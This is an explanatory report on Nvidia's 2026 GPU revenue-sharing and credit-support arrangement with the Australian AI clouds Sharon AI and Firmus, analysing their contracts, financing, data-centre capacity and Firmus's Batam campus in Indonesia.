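# Sharon AI and Firmus: the first AI clouds to use Nvidia's GPU revenue-sharing model

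## What Nvidia announced in July 2026 and the terms needed to follow it

Sharon AI and Firmus are Australian companies that rent out computing power for artificial intelligence. On 1 July 2026 Nvidia, which makes their chips, named them among the first companies to buy chips under a new arrangement. Nvidia sells the chips as usual and promises the companies a minimum income on some of them. In return it takes a share of what they earn above that minimum. Sharon AI is listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange, so it publishes accounts and holds calls with analysts. Firmus discloses far less. Most of the detailed evidence about the arrangement therefore comes from Sharon AI, and Firmus's terms may differ.

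### What an AI cloud sells, and what it pays for first

An AI cloud, or neocloud, is a company whose main business is renting out GPUs for AI. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the kind of chip that does most of the computing when a company trains an AI model or runs a finished one. Running a finished model is called inference. In a June 2026 post, Nvidia said demand for AI clouds comes from AI labs, enterprises, governments and digital service providers, and it listed both Firmus and Sharon AI among its partners. On Sharon AI's *Q2 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), held on 6 August, chief executive James Manning described the company's product as GPU rental, software and fast storage in one service.

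GPU rental is usually priced by the GPU-hour, meaning one GPU rented for one hour. Companies tend to announce contracts as a lump sum, which can be converted to an hourly price. Sharon AI has a five-year, $373 million contract for 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs (a different product from the one in its Nvidia deal). Five years is about 43,800 hours, so the contract covers roughly 90 million GPU-hours at about $4.16 each. Manning's own figure was "over $4".

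That contract is take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the capacity it has reserved whether or not it uses it. Manning gave the example that Sharon AI earns the same whether the customer runs the machines 100% or 40% of the time. The total contract value is the sum of what all customers have committed to pay over the whole term of their contracts, which Sharon AI (2026) put at $8.8 billion in August. This is not revenue, and it can shrink if customers change or end their contracts. More than half of it, about $4.9 billion, is the minimum that Nvidia has promised, so the total is a poor guide to how much demand Sharon AI has found elsewhere.

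Before any of this money arrives, the AI cloud has to pay for the GPUs, the networking equipment that links them, storage, and the ordinary processors that work alongside them. It also needs a building with enough electricity and cooling. It can build one or rent space and power in another company's data centre, which is called colocation. Sharon AI mostly uses colocation, which spares it the cost and risk of construction but makes it depend on its landlords to be ready on time. Manning named data centre readiness and hardware delivery as the two things most likely to delay the company's revenue.

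Manning also gave analysts an example timeline. In month one, a customer signs and prepays part of the price, and Sharon AI orders the hardware. Delivery takes three to four months, and the final payment to suppliers is due on delivery. Installation takes another two to four weeks, and monthly revenue starts in month five. Sharon AI's accounts show the effect of this delay on a company that is growing quickly. In the first half of 2026, it made about $311 million of advance payments for equipment and earned $2.2 million of revenue. Customers' deposits brought in about $144 million, less than half of the advance payments.

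### Why lenders hold back

For large clusters, lenders mostly cover the gap. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) describes the difficulty as a circle. An AI cloud needs money, a customer and a data centre. Lenders want a contract backed by a financially strong customer before they lend. To win that customer, the AI cloud must show that it has enough equity (shareholders' money) to put down deposits on equipment. Shareholders would like to see the customer and the lender first, and data centre owners want both in place before they rent out space. AI clouds do break the circle, often with the help of a private equity firm that knows all the parties, but the process is slow and favours a particular kind of deal.

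In that deal, a hyperscaler (a very large technology company such as Microsoft, Google or Meta) signs or guarantees a five-year take-or-pay contract. The lender can then largely ignore the AI cloud's own finances and consider whether the hyperscaler will pay. This backing appears to lower interest rates substantially. CoreWeave, a large American AI cloud, paid 5.9% on part of a loan backed by Meta's commitment, while its ordinary five-year bonds yielded around 10%.

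Young companies don't fit this pattern. Nishball and colleagues report that startups funded by venture capital often have plenty of cash but want large clusters on short contracts, so that they can get to their next funding round and then buy more. Companies that specialise in inference refuse to sign for longer than a year. A lender asked to fund six years of hardware against one year of rent has to form a view on what GPUs will rent for in years two to six, and it has little to go on. AI clouds and their customers negotiate prices privately, few good price indices exist, and there is no active derivatives market in GPU rental that would give a price for later years. (SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published this account, sells price data and due diligence to GPU lenders. It should know what they worry about, though it also gains if they lend more.)

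The few AI clouds still offering one-year rentals can therefore set harsh terms. Some have asked customers to pay the full contract value in advance.

### The announcement

Nvidia described a similar problem in its blog post of 1 July. It wrote that emerging AI companies have had limited access to expensive infrastructure, "with even long-term commitments insufficient to unlock financing for compute." In this account, lenders' doubts that young customers will survive to honour long contracts are a bigger problem than customers signing short ones.

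On the August call, Manning said that the customers Sharon AI was talking to about its Nvidia-backed GPUs mostly wanted terms of three to five years, and that the vast majority would be on take-or-pay. If those talks lead to contracts on such terms, Nvidia's support for Sharon AI mainly helps it serve customers who lack strong credit, and only secondarily makes short rentals possible. But these were still talks, described by a chief executive with an interest in supporting the share price, and the mix of contracts could easily end up shorter.

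Nvidia calls its remedy a revenue-sharing and credit-support model. AI clouds obtain Nvidia hardware and sell cloud services that run on it. Nvidia expects two sources of income: its "standard product revenue", the ordinary price of the hardware, and a share of the cloud revenue on what it calls the supported capacity. Supported capacity means the GPUs that both Nvidia's commitment and the revenue share cover, which may be only part of a site.

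Credit support is, in general terms, a commitment by Nvidia that makes lenders and investors more willing to fund an AI cloud's GPUs. The July post does not explain what it consists of, but Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, was more specific on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 26 August. She said that Nvidia makes a take-or-pay commitment on part of a facility's capacity, which gives lenders a minimum revenue to count on. Independent lenders and investors still decide whether to fund each project. "We're not making loans," Kress said. The guaranteed price is the minimum price that Nvidia commits to. Incremental revenue is what a customer pays above that price, and the AI cloud and Nvidia share it.

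Kress also gave a slightly different reason for the scheme from the one in July. She said lenders typically want an AI cloud to commit its entire capacity to one long-term customer, and Nvidia's guarantee lets the cloud serve many customers instead. Nvidia also has reason to want a wider set of buyers because, as Nishball and colleagues point out, hyperscalers are developing their own chips.

The intended customers are startups, model builders, enterprises, research organisations and regional AI companies. Nvidia named Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI as examples of where demand is heading, but the post is not evidence that any of them has signed with Sharon AI or Firmus.

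Nvidia said Sharon AI is deploying up to 40,000 GB300 GPUs. The GB300 is Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system, which it sells in racks. Firmus is building a campus in Batam, Indonesia, that Nvidia expects to reach 360 megawatts and up to 170,000 GPUs. Both are to follow DSX, Nvidia's reference design for large AI data centres, which it calls AI factories.

These figures are maximums, not orders, and Nvidia did not state how much of the Batam campus is supported capacity. The announcement therefore does not establish that Nvidia has guaranteed revenue on 170,000 GPUs.

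Nvidia said the two companies are "among the first" to work with it on this model, which some press reports shortened to "the first". Nvidia's wording seems accurate, since Nishball and colleagues wrote a few days later that many other AI clouds had such backing but had not yet made it public. They also expect each AI cloud to negotiate its own guaranteed price and revenue share, so Sharon AI's terms may not apply to Firmus.

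Sharon AI had already announced the first deal on 12 June. The six-year agreement covered 72 megawatts in Australia and the same 40,000 GPUs, and the announcement described revenue sharing and credit support in much the same words. In July, Nvidia added that it meant to offer this model more widely.

Sharon AI has since begun using its own term, "AICP", which Manning mentioned several times on the August call without spelling out the letters. When an analyst asked about the 72 megawatts in the Nvidia partnership, Manning answered about "the AICP program that we've been running for the 40,000 GPUs", and elsewhere he spoke of reselling that capacity to AI companies. AICP therefore appears to be Sharon AI's name for finding customers for its Nvidia-backed GPUs. It is not additional hardware, so adding it to Sharon AI's total capacity would count the same GPUs twice.

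### Nvidia still sells the GPUs

Sharon AI and Firmus still have to find the money for their GPUs, although some press coverage gave the impression that AI clouds now get the chips first and pay for them out of later earnings. The Next Web opened *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (2026) by reporting that AI clouds receive chips in exchange for a share of future revenue, "rather than paying the full cost upfront." Further down, it correctly reported that Nvidia collects its standard product revenue and then a further cut, which is hard to reconcile with the headline. Quartz reported that startups and enterprises would get computing power without having to finance the hardware themselves, which is true of the startups because they are renting it.

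Kress's account in August leaves little doubt that Nvidia earns money twice, first from selling the hardware and later from its share of the rent. The headline of James (2026), *Nvidia offers to take a cut of AI cloud revenue*, is correct, as the cut is in addition to hardware sales. *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers* (Chen, 2026) also correctly explains that Nvidia receives the revenue share in return for financial guarantees, so the share is not payment for the chips.

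Under the new model, as in an outright purchase, an AI cloud buys GPUs with its own equity and debt and must raise the money before the first customer pays. In an outright purchase, Nvidia makes no commitment to support the AI cloud's revenue. The new model changes how much lenders will advance and on what terms, and what the AI cloud gives up in return.

### What to check in such a deal

A deal like this is easiest to follow in the order its steps must happen, because a failure at one step usually makes the later ones irrelevant.

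1. Site and customers. Does the AI cloud have space and power under contract, and from whom? How much of its claimed demand comes from customers other than Nvidia?
2. The contract with Nvidia. The terms to look for are the guaranteed price, the number of years, the GPUs it covers and the split of incremental revenue. A headline total can hide a low price per GPU-hour.
3. Money. A guarantee helps to raise a loan but is not itself a loan, so one needs to know what lenders have actually signed and how much shareholders have put in.
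4. Delivery. The milestone to watch is acceptance, the customer's confirmation that a GPU cluster has passed its tests, after which billing starts. It can matter for cash in other ways as well: on a separate $950 million contract, Sharon AI reported in August 2026 that acceptance also triggered the release of cash held in escrow.
5. Resale. Who rents the supported capacity, for how long, and at what price above the guaranteed one?
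6. Losses. If rents fall, Nvidia's guarantee puts a floor under the AI cloud's revenue. Whether that floor is high enough to repay lenders is one matter, and whether it leaves anything for shareholders is another.

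## Sharon AI: its business, sites, customers and planned GPUs

James Manning, Andrew Leece and Nick Hughes-Jones founded Sharon AI in Sydney, according to the press report *Sharon AI Shares Surge as Company Secures $1.8bn Data Centre Deal*. Two years before Nvidia's announcement, it was still a very small business, with revenue of $438,292 for 2024, according to *SharonAI Holdings Inc*, edgar.tools' summary of its annual accounts. About half of that came in Filecoin, a cryptocurrency that people earn by storing other people's data. Besides storage, the company rented out GPUs and ordinary processors and developed data centre sites in Australia and the United States, according to Quartr's *SharonAI (SHAZ) Registration Filing summary* (2026).

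Sharon AI then moved away from Filecoin, and GPU rental became its main business. It became a certified Nvidia cloud partner in December 2024, according to its annual results (Sharon AI, 2026). Its 2025 revenue was still only $1.57 million, and its net loss was $39.6 million, according to Quartr's *SharonAI (SHAZ) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). All of its large contracts date from 2026.

In December 2025 Sharon AI merged with Roth CH Acquisition Co., a shell company set up to merge with a private business. In February 2026 it listed on Nasdaq and raised $125 million in an offering led by the investment firms Oaktree Capital Management and Two Seas Capital, according to its first-quarter results (Sharon AI, 2026). The parent company is a Delaware corporation with a New York address, but its machines are in Australia and New Zealand.

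The last large piece of the American business was a half share in a joint venture, Texas Critical Data Centers. Sharon AI sold this stake in early 2026 for an agreed $70 million, and the proceeds were more than 40 times its 2025 revenue. The cash-flow statement in Sharon AI (2026), published in August, suggests that the company received about $10 million in cash, a $50 million note (a promise to pay later) and about $10 million in shares. It had turned the note and shares into cash by the end of June, and the shares gained about $5 million before it sold them.

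### Renting halls instead of building them

Sharon AI relies on colocation, mainly with NEXTDC, an Australian data centre operator. In November 2025 the two companies signed a 50-megawatt agreement, which *Sharon AI Signs 50MW Data Center Lease with NextDC* (Oladimeji, 2025) described as an expansion. *Sharon AI signs 50MW lease agreement with NEXTDC in Melbourne, Australia* (Tan, 2025) placed it at NEXTDC's M3 site in Melbourne. Sharon AI also rents from two smaller operators, GreenSquareDC and DigiCo. By November 2026 it had contracted customers at 12 sites, according to *What Does Sharon AI Do?* (Sean, 2026).

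Other companies do much of the remaining work too. World Wide Technology, an American technology services firm, buys, tests and installs the equipment, and VAST Data provides the storage system. In March 2026, *Sharon AI deploying massive NVIDIA B200 cluster* (Bushell-Embling, 2026) described a cluster of about 1,000 GPUs at M3 under Lenovo's "Infrastructure-as-a-Service" scheme. The name suggests that Lenovo supplies that hardware for a recurring fee, in which case Sharon AI doesn't own all of its GPUs either. In August, on the *Q2 2026 SharonAI Holdings Inc Earnings Call* (2026), Manning said that relying on partners meant Sharon AI's technical staff didn't have to grow as fast as some competitors'.

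The main advantage of renting data-centre space is speed. A new data centre can take years to build, partly because of the wait for substations and power lines, while a rented hall usually has a grid connection already. Sharon AI went from 54 megawatts of secured space at the start of 2026 to 212 megawatts in early August, which a company of its size probably couldn't have done by building. Its *Form 10-K*, the annual report that American listed companies file, also gives the saving in capital as a reason for renting.

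Sharon AI leases its sites for several years at a time, so it owes rent whether or not a customer has started paying. Sean thinks Nvidia, the landlords and the lenders all collect before Sharon AI earns anything, which seems right for the period before a cluster starts billing. Leasing also leaves Sharon AI with less collateral for loans. An AI cloud that owns its sites can pledge land, buildings and a grid connection, which should keep some value if GPU rents collapse. Sharon AI can mostly pledge GPUs, which age quickly, and its customers' contracts. A revenue guarantee from Nvidia is therefore probably worth more to Sharon AI than to a company that owns its buildings.

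Competitors can also rent halls, so the model by itself gives Sharon AI little protection against them. Its advantages are the leases it has already signed and its standing with Nvidia. When it filed its annual report, it was one of three certified Nvidia cloud partners operating in Australia.

### "Sovereign" computing and who pays for it

Sharon AI describes its service as sovereign, by which it mainly means that data stays in Australia, on machines run by an Australian company, so that governments and regulated industries can comply with Australian privacy law. Sharon AI (2025) made this case to the government in a submission to a survey on research infrastructure. It argued that public computing for Australian researchers was essentially limited to two national centres, NCI and Pawsey, and presented its planned Melbourne cluster as a key technology for the country.

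Sharon AI's customers are mostly outside Australia. Of those it has named, only the design software company Canva is Australian. Manning said that Canva, the cloud company GMI Cloud and the Indian IT services firm ESDS together accounted for about $1.3 billion of contracts. ESDS accounts for $1.25 billion of that, so Canva's contract can't be worth much more than $50 million, or well under 1% of the total in August. The company describes its three large unnamed customers as "global", and Nvidia is American. Manning said on the call that the company's headquarters are in Australia but its customers are global.

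It's fairly clear why foreign companies would rent machines in Melbourne or New Zealand in 2026. GPUs and powered halls are scarce everywhere, and Sharon AI has some. Manning himself said that what the company solves is scarcity. But scarcity may not last. An Australian government department that has to keep its data onshore would still need a local supplier if GPUs became plentiful, whereas an AI lab from overseas could take its next contract to whichever country was cheapest. The sovereign pitch may yet bring in customers of the first kind, but the contracts signed so far are weak evidence that it has. (A buyer worried about foreign legal control, and not only about where the data sits, would also want to ask about the Delaware parent.)

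### The customer book

Sharon AI's large contracts as of August 2026 were these:

| Customer | Announced | Value | Term | Hardware | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESDS | First quarter | $1.25bn | 5 years, with an option for 2 more | About 8,200 B300 GPUs | Australia (Melbourne and Sydney) |
| Global technology company | May | $950m | 5 years | Several Nvidia GPU clusters | Australia, several data centres |
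| Nvidia | June | $4.9bn minimum | 6 years | Up to 40,000 GB300 GPUs | Australia (apparently Melbourne) |
| Global AI lab | July | $1.32bn | 5 years | Perhaps 7,000 GPUs | New Zealand |
| Global AI platform | August | $373m | 5 years | 2,048 B300 GPUs | Australia |

Sharon AI announced the ESDS contract as an "8K" cluster in the halls of an existing partner. The figure of 8,200 and the two cities come from *Sharon AI Shares Surge as Company Secures $1.8bn Data Centre Deal*, which appears to describe the same contract in Australian dollars. The estimate of 7,000 GPUs for the AI lab is inferred from Sharon AI raising its overall GPU target by 7,000 when it announced the lab's contract, though the increase may not all be for that contract.

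The ESDS and AI platform contracts are for the same chip, so their prices can be compared. ESDS agreed to pay roughly $3.48 per GPU-hour, based on 8,200 GPUs running for five years, or about 359 million GPU-hours. A few months later, the AI platform agreed to pay about $4.16. Part of the difference may be a volume discount, since ESDS took four times as many GPUs, and the contracts may include different amounts of storage. Still, the higher price is consistent with Manning's description of a tight market in which Sharon AI has been able to keep raising prices.

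The amount of storage varies considerably between customers. The ESDS cluster comes with 17.8 petabytes, or a little over two per 1,000 GPUs. Manning said the standard design has three petabytes per 1,000, and that the AI lab had asked for ten. Storage affects site planning because it uses power that could otherwise run GPUs and usually needs air cooling.

It is harder to tell whether the customers can pay. A take-or-pay contract protects Sharon AI only if the customer can keep paying for five years. Three of the five contracts, worth about $2.6 billion together, are with companies that Sharon AI describes but doesn't name, so outsiders can't check their finances. The only large named customer apart from Nvidia is ESDS, which has committed to an average of $250 million a year. Sharon AI's annual report listed customer concentration among its main risks even before the Nvidia agreement increased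 that concentration.

Sean put the contract book at about $9.6 billion and 129 megawatts in November, up from $8.8 billion and 120 megawatts on the August call. He calls the Nvidia agreement Nvidia's AI Compute Program, which is presumably what Sharon AI means by "AICP".

Nvidia's own commitment makes up about half of all this:

| | Total | Nvidia | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract value, August | $8.8bn | $4.9bn | 55% |
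| Contract value, November | $9.6bn | $4.9bn | 51% |
| Contracted megawatts, August | 120 | 72 | 60% |
| Contracted megawatts, November | 129 | 72 | 56% |

Nvidia accounts for a larger share of the megawatts than of the money, even though its contract runs a year longer than the others. In August, its commitment was worth about $11 million per megawatt per year, while the other contracts averaged about $16 million. This gap is to be expected, because Nvidia has promised a minimum and the other customers are paying a market price.

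Nvidia is Sharon AI's main supplier, its largest customer by contract value and the guarantor of most of its contracted capacity. If Nvidia ran into trouble or changed its strategy, that would affect Sharon AI's supply, sales and guarantees at once.

Sharon AI had signed more than $2.2 billion of contracts by mid-May, before the Nvidia agreement, so it could win large customers without a guarantee. Within eight weeks of announcing the agreement, it signed another $1.7 billion of contracts with the AI lab and the AI platform. Manning said the programme "really put us on the map globally", and the timing is consistent with that. But he has an interest in saying so, and rising demand for GPUs could explain the new contracts equally well.

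### Secured, contracted and operating capacity

Sharon AI's announcements contain several megawatt figures, the largest of which overstates the size of the business. Secured capacity is data centre space and power that the company has arranged with landlords, some of it for delivery as late as the end of 2027. Contracted capacity is the part that a customer, or Nvidia, has committed to pay for. Operating capacity is the part where machines are running and customers are paying.

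Secured capacity stood at 54 megawatts at the start of 2026. By May the company expected more than 100 megawatts by early 2027, up from an earlier plan for 70, according to MarketBeat's *SharonAI Holdings, Inc. Class A Common Stock Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). From June it published secured and contracted figures together, along with a target for the number of GPUs it would have deployed by mid-2027:

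| Date (2026) | Secured MW | Contracted MW | Contracted MW without Nvidia | GPU target for mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | 132 | 102 | 30 | 55,000 |
| July | 132 | 116 | 44 | 62,000 |
| 4 August | 132 | 120 | 48 | 64,000 |
| 6 August | 212 | 120 | 48 | 64,000 |

The fourth column is calculated by subtraction, not reported by Sharon AI. It's needed because the company described all 102 megawatts in June, and all 116 in July, as "contracted to end customers". Both totals include Nvidia's 72 megawatts, but the end customers in the ordinary sense are the companies that will eventually rent that capacity. DataCenterNews Asia Pacific reported in August that only 12 megawatts remained uncontracted, which was correct on the company's definition. If Nvidia's 72 megawatts are also counted as lacking end customers, Sharon AI still had to find users for 84.

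Sharon AI announced the Nvidia agreement as 72 megawatts of "new data center capacity", but its total rose by at most 32 megawatts between May and June, from just over 100 to 132. About 40 megawatts of the space for Nvidia's programme was probably already in the May figure, although that figure may instead have included space that the company later dropped. If the space was already counted, Sharon AI had lined up, or at least expected, more than half of the 72 megawatts before the agreement was public, and Nvidia's commitment mostly changed the company's ability to fill the halls with GPUs.

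The June announcement gave the location only as Australia. In August, when an analyst asked whether the company would resell Nvidia's capacity first or sell its remaining space, Manning mentioned the programme "to resell the space in Melbourne" and said its design and delivery dates were settled. The 50-megawatt lease at NEXTDC's M3, the obvious candidate, is too small for 72 megawatts, and at least some of the ESDS machines also appear to be going to NEXTDC in Melbourne. Sharon AI must therefore have taken more space, from NEXTDC or from someone else.

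The 80 megawatts Sharon AI added on 6 August are also in Australia, with a new data centre partner. Manning expected the first megawatts in late 2026 or the first quarter of 2027 and the rest during 2027, but declined to give much more detail. The 80 megawatts and the 12 it already had left made up the 92 megawatts that the company described as available to sell.

Sharon AI didn't change its target of 64,000 GPUs when it added those 80 megawatts. Manning explained that the company first secures space, then designs the cluster, then offers it to customers with a delivery date, so the new space had no machines assigned to it yet. At the density of the Nvidia project (40,000 GPUs in 72 megawatts), 212 megawatts would hold well over 100,000 GPUs. The target therefore roughly matches the capacity under contract in August. Nvidia's programme accounts for up to 40,000 of the 64,000 GPUs, and all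 other customers account for about 24,000. If Nvidia's programme is late or stops short of its maximum, the company will miss the target even if every other customer's cluster arrives on time.

Operating capacity is much smaller than either of the other figures. Two days after the August call, BTW Media (2026) observed that Sharon AI's commitments had grown faster than public evidence of powered halls, accepted hardware and cash. The company has since said, according to Sean, that power was on in November at all 12 sites with contracted customers. But a site can have power without having all it will eventually need, and the company expected to be billing for only 30 of its 129 contracted megawatts from January 2027.

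## Firmus: its business, campuses and planned GPUs

Firmus Technologies is a private company with a larger business and bigger plans than Sharon AI. Oliver Curtis, Tim Rosenfield and Jonathan Levee founded it in 2019 to mine Bitcoin and turned to AI data centres in 2024, according to Information Age's *Australian data centre company Firmus scraps ASX float* (2026). Curtis and Rosenfield appear to share the job of chief executive. Sources differ on where the company is based. Information Age places its headquarters in Tasmania, and *What Does Firmus Do?* (Sean, 2026) places it in Sydney. A joint release from June 2025, *MPA and Firmus Technologies to Study Seawater Cooling for Sustainable AI Infrastructure* (Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore, 2025), called it a Singapore-based company.

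### A cooling company that became an AI cloud

Firmus got into AI through cooling, in Singapore. Octus, a credit research firm, reports that Firmus joined STT GDC, a Singapore data centre operator, in a venture called Sustainable Metal Cloud. The venture offered Nvidia GPUs as a cloud service from STT GDC's buildings, using a Firmus system called HyperCube. According to a September 2024 newspaper article cited by Octus, STT GDC invested $100 million in 2023, so Firmus probably began moving away from Bitcoin before 2024.

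HyperCube was then an immersion system, in which the computers sit in tanks of liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. The liquid carries their heat away, replacing most of the fans and chilled air. According to the article, HyperCube halved the power consumption of STT GDC's data centres. This is plausible for the electricity used for cooling but hard to believe for total consumption, because the computers usually use more than half of the total and better cooling reduces their use only a little.

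Efficient cooling matters most where the grid connection is the limit. Suppose a 360-megawatt site spends 30% on top of its computers' own consumption on cooling and other overheads. It can then run about 277 megawatts of computers. At 10%, it can run about 327. The extra 50 megawatts would be enough for roughly 25,000 more GPUs, with no new power line. (These percentages are only an illustration. Firmus made general claims about efficiency when it announced its Nvidia deal but gave no measurements.)

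The 2025 agreement with the port authority was to study modular AI data centres cooled by seawater, and didn't commit Firmus to building one. By June 2026 Firmus was describing HyperCube more broadly, as a liquid-cooled design developed in Australia and matched to Nvidia's DSX blueprints. Following DSX should make it easier to install each new generation of Nvidia's racks, but it also makes HyperCube less distinctive, since other AI clouds can do the same.

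Nvidia is both a supplier to Firmus and a shareholder in it. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Data Center Builder Firmus Raises $505 Million* (2026) reported that Nvidia joined a $505 million funding round in April 2026, led by the investment firm Coatue. Nvidia also backed a larger round in mid-2026, alongside Blackstone and Jane Street. In October, Firmus tried to list on the Australian stock exchange (ASX), but withdrew on the 9th after investors showed too little interest at the price. Later that month, The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Back GPU Cloud Provider Firmus* reported that Nvidia was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars more. As a shareholder, Nvidia has reasons beyond their contract to help Firmus through a bad year, although it could also decide to stop investing.

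### What Firmus sells, and where

Firmus buys Nvidia systems, installs them in halls it owns or leases, and rents the systems out in large blocks on multi-year take-or-pay contracts. Sean reports revenue of $50.8 million for the year to June 2026 and a loss of $68.2 million. Firmus booked only $1,327 of the revenue in Australia.

By November, two sites were running, with about 46 megawatts in total. The larger has 42 megawatts in a Melbourne data centre owned by CDC Data Centres, and its customer is Meta. The other, in Singapore, has about 4 megawatts and presumably brought in most of the $50.8 million in revenue. If all of that revenue came from renting out GPUs in Singapore, the site earned about $13 million per megawatt in the year. That is a believable rate for an AI cloud, though the revenue may include other services.

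Firmus plans to add about 865 megawatts in five projects. OpenAI is the customer for the Malaysian part and signed a contract for two sites there in September 2026, according to *Firmus seeks $5bn in its ASX float at a $10.5bn value* (Dina, 2026).

| Site | Power | Known customers | Status in late 2026 | Nvidia revenue sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 42 MW | Meta | Running | None announced |
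| Singapore | About 4 MW | None named | Running | None announced |
| Launceston, Tasmania | 84 MW | None named | To come | None announced |
| Kuala Lumpur area, Malaysia | About 420 MW | OpenAI | To come | None announced |
| Batam, Indonesia | Up to 360 MW | None named | First capacity due in early 2027 | Yes |

The figures for Singapore and Malaysia come from subtraction. The Malaysian figure also depends on the assumption that Firmus counts Batam at its full size and has only one project in Tasmania.

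Batam makes up about 40% of what Firmus has running or planned, and it is the only site where Nvidia has publicly agreed to share revenue and support credit. The customers listed for each site probably explain why. A lender can rely on Meta to pay for Melbourne, so Firmus has little need for Nvidia's backing there. OpenAI has weaker finances than Meta but is still one of the best-known buyers of computing in the world. The Batam customers are meant to be younger and smaller companies, which a bank would trust much less to pay.

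### The Batam campus

In June 2026, Firmus and DayOne, a Singapore-based data centre company, announced a campus on Batam, an Indonesian island just south of Singapore. It is Firmus's first project in Indonesia. Firmus says the two companies are developing the campus in partnership, and BTW Media's *Firmus and DayOne build Nvidia-backed Batam AI campus* reports that DayOne is building it.

The announcement didn't give the source of the campus's electricity. Two months earlier, PLN, the Indonesian state electricity company, had agreed with BP Batam, the agency that runs the island's free-trade zone, to supply a DayOne data centre in the Kabil industrial park. Tasyarani (2026), in *BP Batam, PLN sign deal to power city’s second hyperscale data center*, reported that the power would arrive in steps during 2026 and 2027. The builder and dates fit the Firmus campus, so Kabil is quite possibly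 the site. But DayOne could have more than one project on the island, so a buyer should ask which site the power contract covers.

The company plans to bring the campus online in the first quarter of 2027, according to Quartz (2026). This must refer to a first phase, because the agreement with Nvidia covers hardware deliveries through 2027 and 2028. Firmus (2026) named three Nvidia platforms for the campus: Grace Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB300; Vera Rubin, its successor; and Vera, the central processor that Nvidia also sells without GPUs. It gave no schedule of megawatts or GPUs by phase.

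The first GPUs will be GB300s. In November Firmus was discussing a loan and bond package of up to about $4 billion, mainly to buy GB300s for Batam, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed AI company Firmus mulls US$1.5 billion bond offering* (2026). Sean found a commitment of $8.3 billion in Firmus's accounts to buy chips for the campus. This commitment is binding, or close to it, whereas the 170,000 GPUs are a maximum. It would come to about $49,000 per GPU if it covered all 170,000. But it could just as well cover fewer complete systems at a higher price, so we can't tell from it how much of the campus Firmus has ordered.

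The intended tenants are "AI-native" companies, which built their products around AI from the start, along with enterprises and software vendors. Many of them will share the campus. Firmus, like Nvidia, argues that such companies outgrow what capital markets will fund. Nvidia is also helping to find tenants. It ended its July post by telling companies that want computing capacity to contact Sharon AI and Firmus.

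### Why build there, and under what rules

Singapore is the region's hub for networks, banks and technology companies, but it is short of power for data centres. Octus notes that the government had restricted their electricity because they used so much. Developers have responded by building just across the water, mostly in Malaysia, which according to Dina has the largest share of a six-gigawatt regional pipeline. Batam, on the other side of Singapore, is a smaller alternative. A company there can employ engineers who live in Singapore and connect to Singapore's cables over a short distance.

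Batam's closeness to Singapore helps with work such as running a chatbot for users there. Models can be trained almost anywhere, so a customer in California renting GPUs for training would care mainly about price and delivery date. Firmus is offering the campus to AI companies worldwide, so Batam's main attraction is probably that it has land and can get power by 2027.

In Indonesia, BP Batam allocates land on the island and handles much of the licensing for businesses in the free-trade zone. A campus of this size would normally also need environmental approval and building permits. Firmus's announcement doesn't mention any of these. DayOne is the builder, so it probably has to obtain most of them, and Firmus could face delays that it can do little about.

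American export rules could matter more. In 2025, a company needed a US licence to ship advanced AI chips to China and several dozen other countries, or to supply companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Indonesia was not among those countries, so an Australian company could in principle install GB300s there without a licence. The users of the machines and the owner of the building raise harder questions. A campus operator with many tenants has to check each of them for a Chinese parent. DayOne was the international arm of GDS, a Chinese data centre operator, until the two separated around the start of 2025, and American officials may ask what ties remain.

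US export rules may also change before 2028. The Business Times wrote in November that the US was increasing its scrutiny of where advanced chips end up. Anyone lending against the later phases of Batam therefore takes on a US policy risk that lenders to a Melbourne site mostly avoid. Neither Firmus nor Nvidia has announced who would bear the cost if a licence requirement stopped deliveries halfway.

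### The Australian programme

Firmus's Australian plans have shrunk a great deal. In 2025 it announced Project Southgate with CDC, a A$73 billion programme to build 1.6 gigawatts of AI data centres around Australia by 2028. In September 2026 Dina still described Southgate as the flagship, with five locations, starting in Launceston. In October, three days before Firmus withdrew its listing, CDC's founder Greg Boorer revealed that the partnership was over because the two sides were "misaligned". Curtis told the news site Startup Daily that they had agreed to end it earlier in the year.

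Firmus's remaining Australian capacity is the 42 megawatts in Melbourne and the 84 planned at St Leonards in Launceston, together about 8% of the original 1.6 gigawatts. CDC is still Firmus's landlord in Melbourne. Firmus may find other partners for the rest, but the full 1.6 gigawatts is no longer planned capacity.

The Melbourne site is probably the one in Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed AI Startup Firmus Signs New Contract Ahead of IPO* (2026), which reported in March that an unnamed global technology company had signed for about 18,400 GB300s in a new Melbourne data centre. Firmus signed that contract three months before it announced the Nvidia arrangement. It had also arranged a separate $10 billion debt facility, led by Blackstone, for the early part of the Australian programme.

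The Australian sites are a useful comparison for Batam because Firmus is installing Nvidia's hardware in both places, and Nvidia is a shareholder in Firmus. In Melbourne, a strong customer and a conventional lender were enough. For Batam, Firmus gave up part of its future revenue to get Nvidia's backing, which it probably would not have done if lenders had been willing to rely on the tenants' credit alone. It is unclear whether that backing has been enough, because Firmus was still looking for money to pay for the chips in November.

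### What is public about the contract with Nvidia

The arrangement runs for about eight years, through 2034. Firmus described the revenue sharing and credit support in similar general terms to Nvidia's in July. It also expects $25 billion to $30 billion during the first six years from "committed offtake agreements", which are contracts to buy a project's output in advance.

This last figure seems the most informative, but it is hard to interpret. Firmus based it on "customer commitments" and didn't name the customers. A take-or-pay commitment from Nvidia is itself a kind of offtake agreement, so the total might include Nvidia's guarantee. This is very important to a lender, because young AI companies have already promised to pay Firmus at least $25 billion if the total counts only tenants, but may have promised much less if it includes the guarantee.

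If all 170,000 GPUs ran for the full six years, the total would work out at $2.80 to $3.36 per GPU-hour. But deliveries continue into 2028, so not all of them will run that long. If they averaged five years, the range would be $3.36 to $4.03. The lower end of these estimates would suit a guaranteed minimum, and the upper end is close to the market prices in Sharon AI's ordinary contracts, so the total is compatible with either reading.

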